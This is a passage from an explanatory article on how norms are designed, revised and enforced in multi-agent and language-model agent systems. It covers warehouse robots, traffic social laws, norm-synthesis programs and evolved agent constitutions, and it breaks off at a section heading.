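# Who makes the norms in societies of AI agents: designers, overseers or the agents themselves

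## What is a norm in a society of AI agents, and who can make one?

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and affect one another. Researchers have studied such systems for decades, and for most of that time programmers wrote each agent's beliefs, goals and plans by hand. Many newer agents are built on a large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots, and exchange messages in ordinary prose, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues describe in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025).

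Agents of either kind interfere with one another unless they share some rules. A norm is a shared standard of what the agents in a group must, may or must not do, or of what the others expect of them. It can come from the designer, who builds the system and sets its first rules; from an overseer, who watches the running system and has authority to correct it; or from the agents themselves.

Warehouse robots give a simple example of why agents need norms. *AI Buzzwords Explained* (2017), an introduction to path planning for groups of robots, describes warehouses in which storage takes up most of the floor and the corridors are too narrow for two robots carrying inventory pods to pass each other. If two robots enter an aisle from opposite ends, they meet in the middle and one has to back out. If both back out and try again, they meet again. The robots could work out a new solution at every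 encounter, but that takes time and computing power. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, count saving this effort among the main uses of norms, because an agent that has a norm for a situation can take the normal action without deliberating.

"Society" is a loose word for such a group. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) reserve it for large populations of autonomous agents that pursue their own objectives under shared rules, and they say no existing system fully qualifies. A fleet that works only for one company's ends would not qualify. The older literature on norms is less strict, and problems such as robots blocking aisles arise whether or not the group counts as a society.

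### Written rules and unwritten habits

The field uses "norm" in two senses, which Morris-Martin and colleagues trace to two separate lines of research. In one, a norm is a prescription, meaning an obligation, permission or prohibition that somebody has issued. An example is "Robots must enter aisle 7 from the north end." This is an explicit norm because agents or people can read it, and all the explicit norms in force make up the society's normative system. In the other, a norm is a convention, a way of behaving that most agents follow and expect of one another. If nearly every unloaded robot backs out for a loaded one, and the loaded robots plan on it, the warehouse has a convention even though no one wrote it down.

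Explicit norms can be very exact. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write each norm as a list of four parts: the condition that brings it into play, the thing it obliges or forbids, the deadline at which it lapses, and the sanction for violating it. One of their examples is almost the aisle problem. Two cars, c1 and c2, stand at opposite ends of a narrowed road, and the norm reads

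(c1 at first end and c2 at second end; **O**(c1 moves and c2 waits); always; c2 pays €10,000)

where **O** marks an obligation and "always" means that the norm never lapses. The mirror image, in which c1 waits and c2 moves, would clear the road just as well. Nothing about the road settles which car goes first, so somebody or something has to.

A convention is not written down, and the agents that follow it may have no concept of a norm. In many simulations, each agent learns which action brings the most reward, and a researcher infers that a norm exists by counting how many agents act the same way. Morris-Martin and colleagues wonder whether this should be called a norm. The doubt is greater with language models, where researchers disagree about which regularities are norms.

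### Making a violation impossible, or making it costly

Suppose the warehouse has settled on one-way aisles. Robots can be made to comply through regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or through sanctioning, which leaves violations possible but penalizes them or rewards the agents that comply. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe the difference in terms of paths, the sequences of states through which the system could pass. A norm marks some paths as violations. Regimentation removes those paths, while a sanction leaves them open but penalizes agents for taking them.

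*TRACS* (2026), a traffic system for warehouse robots, regiments its aisles by giving each one a single direction in the routing map. A robot therefore has no wrong-way route to choose, and head-on conflicts disappear "by construction". The robots then only have to coordinate their use of junctions and of space within an aisle. One-way aisles cause detours, which the software shortens by comparing several nearby entrances and exits for each trip.

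Regimentation is attractive where it works, but *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that it assumes someone can program the agents directly or put up a physical barrier, and that it allows no exceptions. A driver may have good reason to break the speed limit in an emergency, and a robot with a smoking battery may have good reason to leave by the wrong end of the aisle. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, some researchers would not say that a regimented system operates through norms, since its agents have nothing to decide.

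Sanctions leave the agent to decide whether to obey, so their effect depends on what it expects to gain and lose by disobeying. Suppose driving the wrong way saves a robot 40 seconds and the warehouse catches half of all offenders. A robot that tries only to save time will obey if the penalty is a delay of more than 80 seconds, because its expected delay is then more than the 40 seconds it would save. Whoever sets the penalty therefore helps make the norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a speed limit so low that it defeats the purpose of the road. Cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 encourages drivers to ignore the limit, even though its wording stays the same.

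The penalty need not come from a central authority. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enforcement by an institution, by other agents and by the agent on itself. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) applies peer enforcement to language-model agents, which can report one another for breaking rules in their prompts. In the simplest version, any agent that another agent reports leaves the game and earns nothing more. The study concerns competitive settings, where one agent's gain is another's loss, so this version also lets any agent remove a rival by reporting it. The paper then presents more robust versions.

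### How a norm spreads, and when it counts

Researchers describe norms as having a life cycle. An influential survey by Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2011) divided it into creation, identification, spreading, enforcement and emergence. Other researchers divide it differently, but most versions contain four steps: something creates the norm, it spreads to other agents, they adopt it, and it emerges once enough of them follow it.

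The steps differ for the two kinds of norm. A robot first has to learn that a written rule about aisle 7 exists. Then it checks the rule against its goals and the other rules it follows, and accepts or ignores it. A convention grows without such a decision. One robot happens to back out when it has no load, and others copy it or find that doing the same saves them time.

Studies differ on what share of agents must follow a behaviour before it counts as a norm. In the simulations that Savarimuthu and Cranefield surveyed, the threshold ranged from 35 to 100 per cent. Morris-Martin and colleagues found that 90 per cent was the usual figure in the work they reviewed. In a few studies, every agent had to conform. In one, a norm only needed more followers than any competing norm, which can be a small share if there are many competitors.

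The choice of threshold matters a good deal when robots meet in an aisle. If robots meet at random in a warehouse where 90 per cent of them follow the convention, both robots follow it in 81 per cent of meetings (0.9 × 0.9). In a warehouse where 35 per cent follow it, both do so in about 12 per cent of meetings. Both warehouses could count as having a norm, although nearly nine in ten meetings in the second would involve at least one robot that ignores it.

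A single percentage also doesn't show where the dissenters are. In their review, Morris-Martin and colleagues describe "sub-conventions", in which an isolated pocket of agents settles on and keeps a different habit. In a warehouse, this might happen in the east wing, where robots seldom meet the rest of the fleet. They also found little or no discussion of how long the share must hold. Most studies treat a norm as having emerged as soon as the share reaches the threshold, though it could fall back below it soon afterwards.

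### Four jobs in making a norm

A norm often has no single maker, because making one involves several jobs. Someone or something has to notice that the group needs a norm, draft it, approve it and enforce it. Yan and colleagues divide the work more finely for systems with sanctions. A "detector" spots actions that a norm covers, an "evaluator" judges them and chooses the sanction, and an "executor" applies it. A "controller" checks whether the sanctions work, and a "legislator" updates the norms. The detector, evaluator and executor all help enforce the norms, and the controller does much of the noticing. The legislator both drafts and approves, but those two jobs are worth separating because a program can draft a rule that only a person may put into force.

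A designer can fix norms offline, before the agents start. In a warehouse, an engineer who foresees robots meeting head-on can build one-way aisles into the routing map. *A Competitive Analysis of Online Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) describes an Amazon Robotics layout in which the storage corridors are single-direction lanes under a system of traffic rules. These rules do not settle everything, because in the crowded area between the corridors and the stations the system still has to plan paths as robots arrive. Offline norms suit a system that the designer fully understands and that does not change. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that if conditions change, someone may have to redesign all the agents, and some organisations cannot stop work for that.

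An overseer can revise norms at runtime, while the robots are moving. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' example of the narrowed road, giving c1 priority works while traffic is light, but when many cars come from c1's side, the queue at the other end grows too long and the norm needs replacing. In the warehouse, a supervisor might see robots piling up at the south end of aisle 7 every afternoon and reverse its direction until evening. The supervisor can leave some of this work to software. In the framework Dell'Anna and colleagues sketch, one component monitors violations and another decides whether and how to revise the norms.

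Agents can make norms themselves without writing anything down, as when robots gradually form a habit of backing out to make way for a loaded robot. They can also make norms deliberately. Robots that keep losing time could complain, propose a rule and vote on it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found a similar practice in lasting communities, which let the people under a rule help change it.

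The table sets out who might do each job in four versions of the warehouse.

| Arrangement | Notices the need | Drafts | Approves | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way aisles in the original map | Designer | Designer | Designer | Routing software |
| A change of direction in mid-shift | Monitoring program | Update program | Human overseer | Routing software |
| A habit of backing out for loaded robots | No one | No one | No one | Time lost in blocked aisles |
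| A robots' vote that needs human consent | Robots | One robot | Robots, then overseer | Robots that report offenders |

Norms can therefore be agent-made to different degrees. In the last arrangement, the robots do most of the rule-making, but a person can block any rule. Even the habit of backing out, which looks most like a norm the agents made themselves, depends on a designer's choices about what the robots can sense, how they learn and what counts as lost time.

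A designer can also steer a convention more directly. In their review, Morris-Martin and colleagues report simulations with "norm entrepreneurs", agents that researchers insert only to suggest a rule. When their suggestions reached around 30 per cent of the population, their rule became the norm, even if a different one had prevailed before. An observer who saw only the final behaviour could easily credit the norm to the whole population. The review acknowledges that someone could use the same technique to undermine the society.

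### Where language-model agents keep their norms

Classical systems usually state explicit norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Bădică and colleagues give the example O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, which a reasoning program can process directly. If the agents obey a set of such rules, a designer can sometimes prove that gridlock will never occur. The drawback is the labour, because people have to translate each norm into logic by hand (*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, 2026).

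A language-model agent can take the norm as a sentence: "Give way to robots with a load, and be considerate in narrow spaces." That might cover situations no programmer listed, such as a robot with a broken wheel. But the proof is lost, because nobody can say exactly what the model takes "considerate" to mean. Bădică and colleagues raise the same problem about words like "harm" and "privacy".

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), all the agents in a society share a constitution, a set of natural-language rules, each with a short name, some guidance and a priority level. When several rules apply, the agents should follow the one with the highest priority.

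Norms for these agents can come from an agent's prompt, the model's training or the platform that hosts the agents, and the source largely determines who can change them. Whoever runs an agent can rewrite its prompt in seconds. Changing the norms that training gives a model requires further training, which is slow, expensive and normally done by the model's developer. According to Lee and colleagues, platforms decide which actions they permit, what information agents can see, how they settle disputes and what follows a violation. One such platform is Moltbook, a social network where large numbers of agents post, comment and vote. Its public records do not show how far an agent acts on its own decisions and how far its user prompted it, so it could be hard to attribute a norm that appeared there to the agents.

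The classical life cycle also fits these agents imperfectly. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that the usual definition of emergence assumes that norms spread by a known mechanism, such as learning or punishment, which the experimenter built in. With language models the mechanism may be unknown. One familiar mechanism, learning by watching others, seems to work badly. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could pick up a community's unfamiliar norms through interaction, and found that they learned only from their own violations, not from watching other agents comply or break the rules. Training hardly improved this. A robot with such a model might have to go the wrong way down aisle 7 and be punished before it learned the rule, however many others it had seen using the north entrance.

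## How do designers set norms before the agents start?

A designer can work out rules like the one for aisle 7 in advance and build them in, so that robots don't have to learn them through punishment. The designer needs enough rules to keep the robots from blocking one another, but not so many that they cannot do their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz turned this balance into a mathematical problem in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992), and added worked traffic laws for robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

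### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz were thinking of buildings where many people program robots separately. One project at Stanford aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building and have members of the department each program their own. No single programmer could plan for every encounter. The robots could negotiate whenever they met, or appeal to a central controller, but there might be too many negotiations or appeals to manage. A social law is a middle course, in which every programmer accepts a few restrictions and can rely on the others to do the same. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

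Formally, a law is a set of constraints. Each is a pair (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* describes the states in which the law forbids it. The designer also chooses "focal" states that agents may need to move between, such as standing at a shelf or at a packing station. A law is useful if an agent that obeys it can find a plan guaranteed to take it from any focal state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

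Every constraint takes an option away from each agent, but it also makes the other agents more predictable, so the remaining options work more reliably. Banning all movement, for example, would prevent every collision between robots, but no robot would reach its destination.

### Two traffic laws for a grid

Suppose several robots share an *n*-by-*n* grid. At each step a robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, and robots collide if they occupy the same square. If the robots cannot sense one another, Shoham and Tennenholtz have them all follow a single fixed loop that visits every square.

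On a 4 by 4 grid, the loop runs right along the bottom row, up the right-hand column and left along the top row. It then snakes back through the remaining squares of the two middle rows to where it began. All the robots advance one square per step, so the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide. The law is useful, since every robot eventually reaches every square, but it is very slow. A robot in the bottom left corner must take 15 steps to reach the square directly above it. On a 100 by 100 grid, the same trip takes 9,999 steps.

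A better law is possible if robots can sense others one square away. Under this law, robots travel on a coarser grid of one-way streets laid over the squares, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and ties go to robots travelling along columns. A robot may change direction only a few times before it leaves the streets, and inside each block it follows a prescribed pattern to reach its destination. A robot can always finish a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid within *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a term that becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The robots still choose where to go and in what order.

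The guarantee holds only for sparse traffic, because the number of robots can grow no faster than the square root of *n*, which means something like ten robots on a 100 by 100 grid. Much of the delay comes from a compulsory wait inside the blocks, which saves energy by reducing stops and starts. If restarting after a stop is only, say, 1.5 times as demanding as an ordinary step, the designer can drop the wait, and trips take only about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate well may be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

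### Why finding a useful law is hard

Shoham and Tennenholtz devised these traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a program could find a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states, and they proved that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. Such a method would also make it possible to solve many other problems quickly that have no known fast general method.

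Their proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, which is the problem of setting a list of true-or-false switches so that many three-way conditions all hold. The same problem can arise in designing a law for a robot that has to pass a row of junctions, each with three possible manoeuvres. Every manoeuvre has an opposite, and it works only if the law bans that opposite everywhere. Overtaking on the left, for example, might work only if nobody may overtake on the right. The law cannot both allow a manoeuvre and ban it, so a ban that gets the robot through the second junction may rule out a manoeuvre it needs at the ninth. With 30 such pairs, there are about a billion ways to choose which manoeuvre in each pair to ban, and with 60 there are about a billion billion.

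NP-completeness is less discouraging than it sounds because it describes the hardest cases, and a designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified easier cases. If an agent's state splits into separate components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component, computing time grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate. More expressive laws don't necessarily make the problem harder. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, by Galimullin and Kuijer, lets a law's conditions refer to what groups of agents could bring about, and the problem remains NP-complete.

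Designers may also have several useful laws to choose from. In *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prefer the one with the fewest constraints, because it leaves an agent the most room to adapt when its abilities or goals change. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (2000), they also consider simplicity.

### Searching for norms that agents would keep

All of this assumes that the agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) looked instead for stable laws, which give an agent no reason to deviate. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018) uses simulation to search for stable norms, and its method also does not require the designer to list every possible conflict in advance.

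Their program, SENSE, simulates cars crossing a junction on a 7 by 7 grid. The cars start with no norms. When two of them collide, the program records what each could see just beforehand and creates alternative norms for that situation. One might require the car on the left to give way, another the car on the right, a third both cars and a fourth neither. The program gives each norm to a quarter of the cars and runs the simulation again to see how well each norm works.

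How well a norm works can depend on other norms. A car that stops at a junction avoids one collision, but the car behind may hit it unless another norm requires cars to keep their distance. A designer who set the junction rule without considering other norms could easily miss this.

After each simulation, a norm spreads or shrinks according to

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

where a norm's fitness is the average reward of the cars that follow it, weighted by how often each combination of norms occurs. In an example that Morales and colleagues work through, half the cars never give way and half give way to cars on their left. A car that never gives way earns 1 when it comes from the left and meets a car that yields. In its three other possible encounters it crashes and earns 0, so its norm has a fitness of 0.25. The yielding norm earns 0, 1, 0.45 and 0.66 in its four encounters,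 which gives about 0.53. (The two middling figures are for cars that stopped, some of which were hit from behind.) The average fitness is 0.39, so the yielding norm's share rises from 50 to 68 per cent. The program repeats the process until one norm has displaced its rivals in every situation.

SENSE found norms for up to 89 interdependent traffic situations, and in the best settings every run converged. Once all the cars followed the same set of norms, no car could do better by switching to another set. But this stability depends on the rewards the researchers chose: 1 for moving ahead safely, 0.7 for stopping, 0.35 for having to accelerate and 0 for a collision. If the rewards gave more weight to punctuality, cars might abandon the same norms. The simulated cars also always obeyed the norms they held, so the experiment does not test whether a car would break a norm to save time.

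### Norms that depend on the past

The original kind of social law depends only on the present state. Some norms, such as a limit on how many support requests an agent can make in an hour, also depend on past events. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues represent such a norm as a small machine whose internal state tracks the relevant history.

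In their running example, one agent can ask another to work, and the designer wants the worker to have two consecutive rests after each job. The norm begins in a state that permits requests. When work starts, it switches to a state that forbids them, and it lifts the ban only after the worker has rested twice. A rule based only on whether the worker is resting would treat the first and second rests the same, so it would have to either always forbid requests during rest or allow one too early.

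To find such norms automatically, Alechina and colleagues add an imaginary player to their model of the system. This player can only forbid actions to the others, and any of its strategies that guarantees the designer's objective can serve as the norm. The method is exact, but it can take an enormous amount of computing time. When the objective is that certain agents must be able to do something, such as ambulances being able to park at a hospital, the upper bound on that time is doubly exponential. A doubly exponential expression such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 65,536 when *n* is 4 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. When the objective is that certain agents must be unable to do something, such as hold a road race, the general upper bound is triply exponential. These are worst-case limits, and many problems will be far easier, but the method is realistic mainly for small models with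 short objectives.

When adding a new objective, the designer also has to consider the old ones. A general speed limit of 20 miles per hour would stop the road race, but it would also slow the ambulances. Alechina and colleagues suggest including the earlier objectives in the new search, which protects them but gives the program a longer formula to satisfy.

### Evolving a constitution for language-model agents

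These methods need a formal description of what agents can do, or at least a simulator and a fixed format for norms. For language-model agents that follow rules written in prose, a designer can instead test many sets of rules and keep what works.

Hjelmblom had already done this with formal norms in *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems*. Three simple agents explored a grid under rules about how close they could get to one another, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly mixed and altered the best sets of rules. Over 100 generations, the top score rose from about 0.78, with no restrictions, to just above 0.86, or roughly three more squares visited per run.

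*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* applies the idea to prose. Six language-model agents live on a 6 by 6 grid for 40 turns and can see only the squares next to them. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. On each turn an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns the simulation eliminates the agent that has deposited least, so at most two of the six survive, and an agent can save itself by sabotaging a teammate.

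The researchers score each run with the formula

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents alive at the end and C measures attacks and thefts, reaching its maximum of 1 at ten. Since V cannot exceed one third, survival adds at most 0.1 and the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. A language model repeatedly rewrote it, using the current rules and their score, productivity and conflict rate. Two simulations tested each new version. Three populations of ten constitutions evolved separately for 30 rounds. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each moved to a neighbouring population, so that good rules could spread without all three populations getting stuck on similar constitutions.

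The researchers compared the winning constitution with three others. The first was the adversarial starting point. People wrote the second, which had instructions for agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third in a single attempt from a description of the game. Each score is an average of ten runs.

| Constitution | Score | Project completion | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
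|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Human-written | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written once by a model | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first begins, "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Under another, agents should broadcast only when they find a square with at least two needed resources. Under the human-written rules, an agent carrying wood often announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. According to the researchers, agents with the same specific rules can predict one another and have little need to talk.

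That explanation is plausible, but the search history suggests that silence accounted for less of the improvement than the table implies. By round 18, the best constitution had already reached 0.517, while agents still used a quarter of their actions on messages and gifts. The near-silent version in round 23 raised this to 0.577. Messages also take an unusual amount of time away from work in this world, because sending one uses a whole turn. Agents that could talk while they worked might lose much less by talking.

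### How far to trust the evolved score

The search selected constitutions by the same score that the researchers then used to judge them. One evolved rule reads, "Minimizing conflict protects score." Selecting this way is legitimate if the score captures everything the designer wants, but it makes a high score weak evidence that the rules are good in any wider sense. When the researchers varied the weights in the scoring formula, the evolved constitution beat the human-written one every time. But the two had the same survival rate and no conflict, so any formula that gives weight to productivity must favour the evolved one, which was more productive.

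The comparison with human design is even weaker, because the experiment mostly compares tested rules with untested ones. The search could learn from about 180 simulations, whereas "Be helpful" is general advice that nobody wrote for this game. A person who had watched a few runs might well have thought of telling agents to deposit what they carry. The model-written constitution was also at a disadvantage. The researchers describe Claude as knowing the objective, but the published prompt leaves out the scoring formula and says that the game has no explicit winner. It also says that agents can carry only one resource at a time, although the specification sets no limit.

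The published figures are also inconsistent. Six agents act for the first ten turns, then five, four and three, which makes 180 individual turns at most. According to the specification, an agent gathers one unit per turn. Completing 91 per cent of both projects takes about 273 units, more than the agents could have gathered even if they had done nothing else. Some part of the published description must be wrong or incomplete. The ranking of the constitutions may still hold, since they all presumably ran in the same simulator, but the productivity figures are hard to interpret.

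Finally, every run used the same small world, random seed and agent model, GPT-OSS-120B, which also rewrote the constitutions. The researchers did not test whether the rules work in other worlds or with other agents, and they list scale and generality as open questions. The results support only the conclusion that in this game, specific rules refined by trial and error beat untested general ones by a wide margin. How evolved rules compare with rules that agents vote on is a separate question.

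### What designers cannot foresee

Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that the assumption that a designer knows the system in advance fits open systems poorly, because outsiders build some of the agents and agents join and leave. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already acknowledged this in 1995, and they also asked how a few agents that broke the rules might affect a society that relied on every agent obeying them.

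Their own traffic law builds in such assumptions. The size of its blocks depends on the number of robots, so a warehouse that doubled its fleet might have to redraw the streets. The law also forbids a robot to stop unless the robot ahead has stopped or another part of the law requires it. If a robot breaks down in a one-way street, the robots behind it can wait there indefinitely while still obeying the law.

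Simulation can help designers find conflicts they hadn't thought of, such as the car hit from behind after giving way, but only if the simulator can produce them. For example, SENSE would not create a norm for icy roads unless somebody had put ice in the simulation.

Some rules work in more settings than others. Keeping right works for almost any destination and any number of robots, and a designer can see why without simulating any routes. The evolved constitution is much more specific to its world, because its rules refer to wood, stone and gems, and to an elimination every ten turns. If the teams needed a fourth material, or the eliminations came every five turns, some of those rules would be wrong, and someone would have to run the search again or revise the rules while the agents were working.

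## How do overseers and central systems change norms while agents run?

The simplest way to revise norms in a running system is for a person to read its logs and change the norms that cause problems. Suppose a robot breaks down in a one-way aisle and a dozen others wait behind it because they aren't allowed to reverse. An engineer who reads the log can find where the queue began and add an exception that lets robots back out if the one ahead hasn't moved for a minute. The next day's log will show whether the change helped or led to collisions.

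The engineer can also use information that never reached the log, such as a phone call about a spilled pallet. But Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues call designing norms by hand "time-consuming and error-prone" in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*. They propose a central program that repeats the engineer's steps continuously. It detects problems, examines what happened just before them, drafts a norm and measures whether the norm helps.

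### IRON learns from collisions

Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced the program IRON in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013). They tested it on a simulated junction where two roads cross on a 19 by 19 grid. Three cars enter at every time step, or tick, which keeps the roads crowded. Each car sees only the squares to its left, ahead and to its right. The simulation starts with no norms.

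In one typical run, the first collision came at tick 13. When cars collide, IRON goes back one tick, picks one of the cars involved, and looks up what that car could see and what it did. Suppose a car on its left was heading right, across its path, and it drove on anyway. IRON then forbids any car in the same position to do so:

(car on left heading right, nothing ahead, nothing on right; **F**(drive on))

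where **F** marks a prohibition. It sends this norm to every car. At this stage the norm is only a guess, since the other car could have stopped instead, so IRON keeps two scores for it. *Effectiveness* measures how safe cars are when they obey the norm, and *necessity* measures how dangerous it is to break it. After each tick in which cars obey or break the norm, IRON calculates a reward for the score concerned:

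effectiveness reward = safe cases ÷ (safe cases + 5 × collisions), among cars that obeyed

necessity reward = 2 × collisions ÷ (2 × collisions + safe cases), among cars that disobeyed

If ten cars obey and one of them crashes anyway, the effectiveness reward is 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.64. If four cars disobey and two crash, the necessity reward is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Each reward then shifts a running average:

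new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new evidence displaces old.

IRON uses these scores to keep, generalise or drop norms. If either score stays below 0.2, allowing for its usual variation, IRON drops the norm. If several norms all score well, differ only in what is in the square to the car's right, and together cover every possibility for that square, IRON replaces them with one norm that ignores it. If the general norm later does badly, IRON splits it up again and keeps the parts that work.

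Cars must break a norm and crash before IRON's necessity score can show that the norm is needed, so on a real road the evidence would consist of accidents. The simulated cars ignored norms at random, 30 per cent of the time in the main experiment, which provided plenty of evidence. If every car always obeyed, there would be no such evidence, and IRON could not identify which of its norms were superfluous.

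In the typical run, IRON tried 16 norms and had reduced them to four by tick 3,349. One made cars stop for traffic crossing from the left, and scored 0.86 for effectiveness and 0.90 for necessity. Another made cars keep their distance by stopping when a car was directly ahead going the same way. Its necessity was only 0.33, because the car in front seldom stops. With these four norms, cars that obeyed no longer caused collisions.

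As long as cars disobeyed no more than half the time, all 100 runs at each violation rate settled on a stable set of norms. In the later paper the limit was 40 per cent, and in both papers IRON failed when disobedience was very high. But 100 runs could end with about 20 different sets of norms. Much of this variation is probably due to chance, since it depends on which cars happen to crash and which of them IRON picks.

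Morales and colleagues also compared IRON's norms with traffic lights. A trip that would take 19 ticks without stops took 27 under the norms and 46 with the lights. The lights were a weak baseline, though, because they let only one of the four incoming lanes move at a time.

### Fewer norms from less evidence

IRON generalises norms cautiously. If it has norms for giving way to ambulances and to police cars, it will not form a general norm for emergency vehicles until it has also learned one for fire engines. If no fire engine ever crashes, IRON never forms the general norm, and the cars have to follow two narrow norms instead.

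In *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2014), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues present a successor, SIMON, which generalises as soon as two suitable norms perform well. For example, it can generalise from norms about ambulances and police cars to one about all emergency vehicles. If the broad norm works badly for fire engines, SIMON creates the missing fire engine norm, marks it as a failure and returns to the separate norms for ambulances and police cars. A "deep" version also looks for similarities between the narrower cases that existing broad norms cover.

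Across 200 simulations of each program, IRON ended with about 8.8 norms containing 18.3 conditions in total. Deep SIMON ended with roughly five norms containing seven conditions, which is about 41 per cent fewer norms and 60 per cent fewer conditions, and its norms were about as effective. But it tried at least 50 per cent more norms than IRON and took 14 to 25 per cent longer to settle.

A compact set is meant to save agents computing effort, but it should also help an overseer, who can read five short norms more easily than nine longer ones. The drawback is that some of those norms apply to situations in which nobody has tested them. Later programs in the same family make other trade-offs. According to Morales, LION is designed to leave agents as much freedom as possible, and DESMON lets its user set how much evidence a norm needs before it comes into force.

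### Learning from whole histories

IRON would handle the broken-down robot poorly, because it assumes that every conflict is caused by something one of the agents involved did exactly one tick earlier. A queue builds up over minutes, so IRON would probably forbid whatever the last robot to join had done. IRON also needs a small vocabulary for describing situations. Three squares with six possible descriptions each allow 216 norms, but ten squares would allow about 60 million. Language-model agents that interact in prose have no fixed list of possible situations.

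Another approach starts from complete records of behaviour. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, assume only that someone has labelled each record good or bad according to whether the system met its objective. The objective need not be something an agent can directly obey. For example, the objective "do not crash" makes a poor norm because no driver fully controls whether a crash happens, but drivers can follow a speed limit.

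In their example, heavy trucks sometimes crash into a barrier at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. In all the bad records, a truck exceeds 15 miles per hour on that stretch, and in the good records none does. A norm that separates them is

(truck on the hill; **F**(truck on the hill above 15 mph); truck off the hill)

where the last part is the deadline. A correct norm must count as violated in every bad record and in no good one. Sometimes no such norm exists. If a robot can safely wait for one tick but causes a jam by waiting for two, and the two ticks look identical in the log, norms of this kind cannot tell the cases apart.

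An older framework by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz uses such data at runtime to estimate how obeying each norm relates to meeting the system's objectives. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues' summary, it can then select an alternative norm, or use knowledge of the agents' preferences to revise a sanction.

Data on obedience and outcomes can help an overseer decide whether to raise the fine for breaking a norm or replace the norm. Suppose the overseer of a road wants to keep waits under two minutes, and a norm gives priority to cars from the north. In quiet hours, waits stay under two minutes 90 per cent of the time when drivers obey and 60 per cent when they don't. If many drivers disobey, the norm seems sound and the fine too low. Knowing what drivers would pay to avoid the wait gives the overseer some idea how far to raise the fine. In the rush hour, the figures might be 40 per cent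 when drivers obey and 70 per cent when they don't. Raising the fine would then make waits worse, so the norm needs replacing.

Such figures can be misleading. If drivers lose patience and break the norm mainly when the road is already jammed, violations will coincide with long waits without having caused them. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a program that has only the records and their labels cannot prove that a revision will work, although some methods with more background knowledge can.

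### Why revising a norm is as hard as writing one

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding a norm that fits all the labelled records is NP-complete, so running the system first and learning from its data doesn't avoid the difficulty that designers face offline. Their proof again starts from 3-SAT, the problem about switches and three-way conditions. For each switch, they invent two events, "on" and "off", and construct records that force exactly one of them to end a prohibition. For each three-way condition, they add a record labelled good in which an agent triggers the prohibition, three events follow, and the agent then does what was forbidden. That record is lawful only if one of the three events ended the prohibition, so a norm that fits every record gives a setting of the switches that meets every condition.

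Finding a set of norms, instead of a single norm, that fits the records is also NP-complete. If such a set exists, there is one with no more norms than bad records, because one norm is enough to rule out each bad record.

An overseer may prefer to change an existing norm as little as possible, perhaps because the system's users have accepted it. Finding a revision within a given distance of the old norm is NP-complete too, even though most of the norm is already there. If the overseer allows a large enough distance, every possible norm falls within it, and the problem becomes the same as writing one from scratch.

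These results concern the worst case and revisions that fit the records perfectly. As future work, Dell'Anna and colleagues propose having a program consider a limited number of revisions and pick the most accurate. Checking a proposed norm is easy even where finding one is hard, so a program can quickly show an overseer which past records the norm would have classified wrongly.

### Silk only recommends

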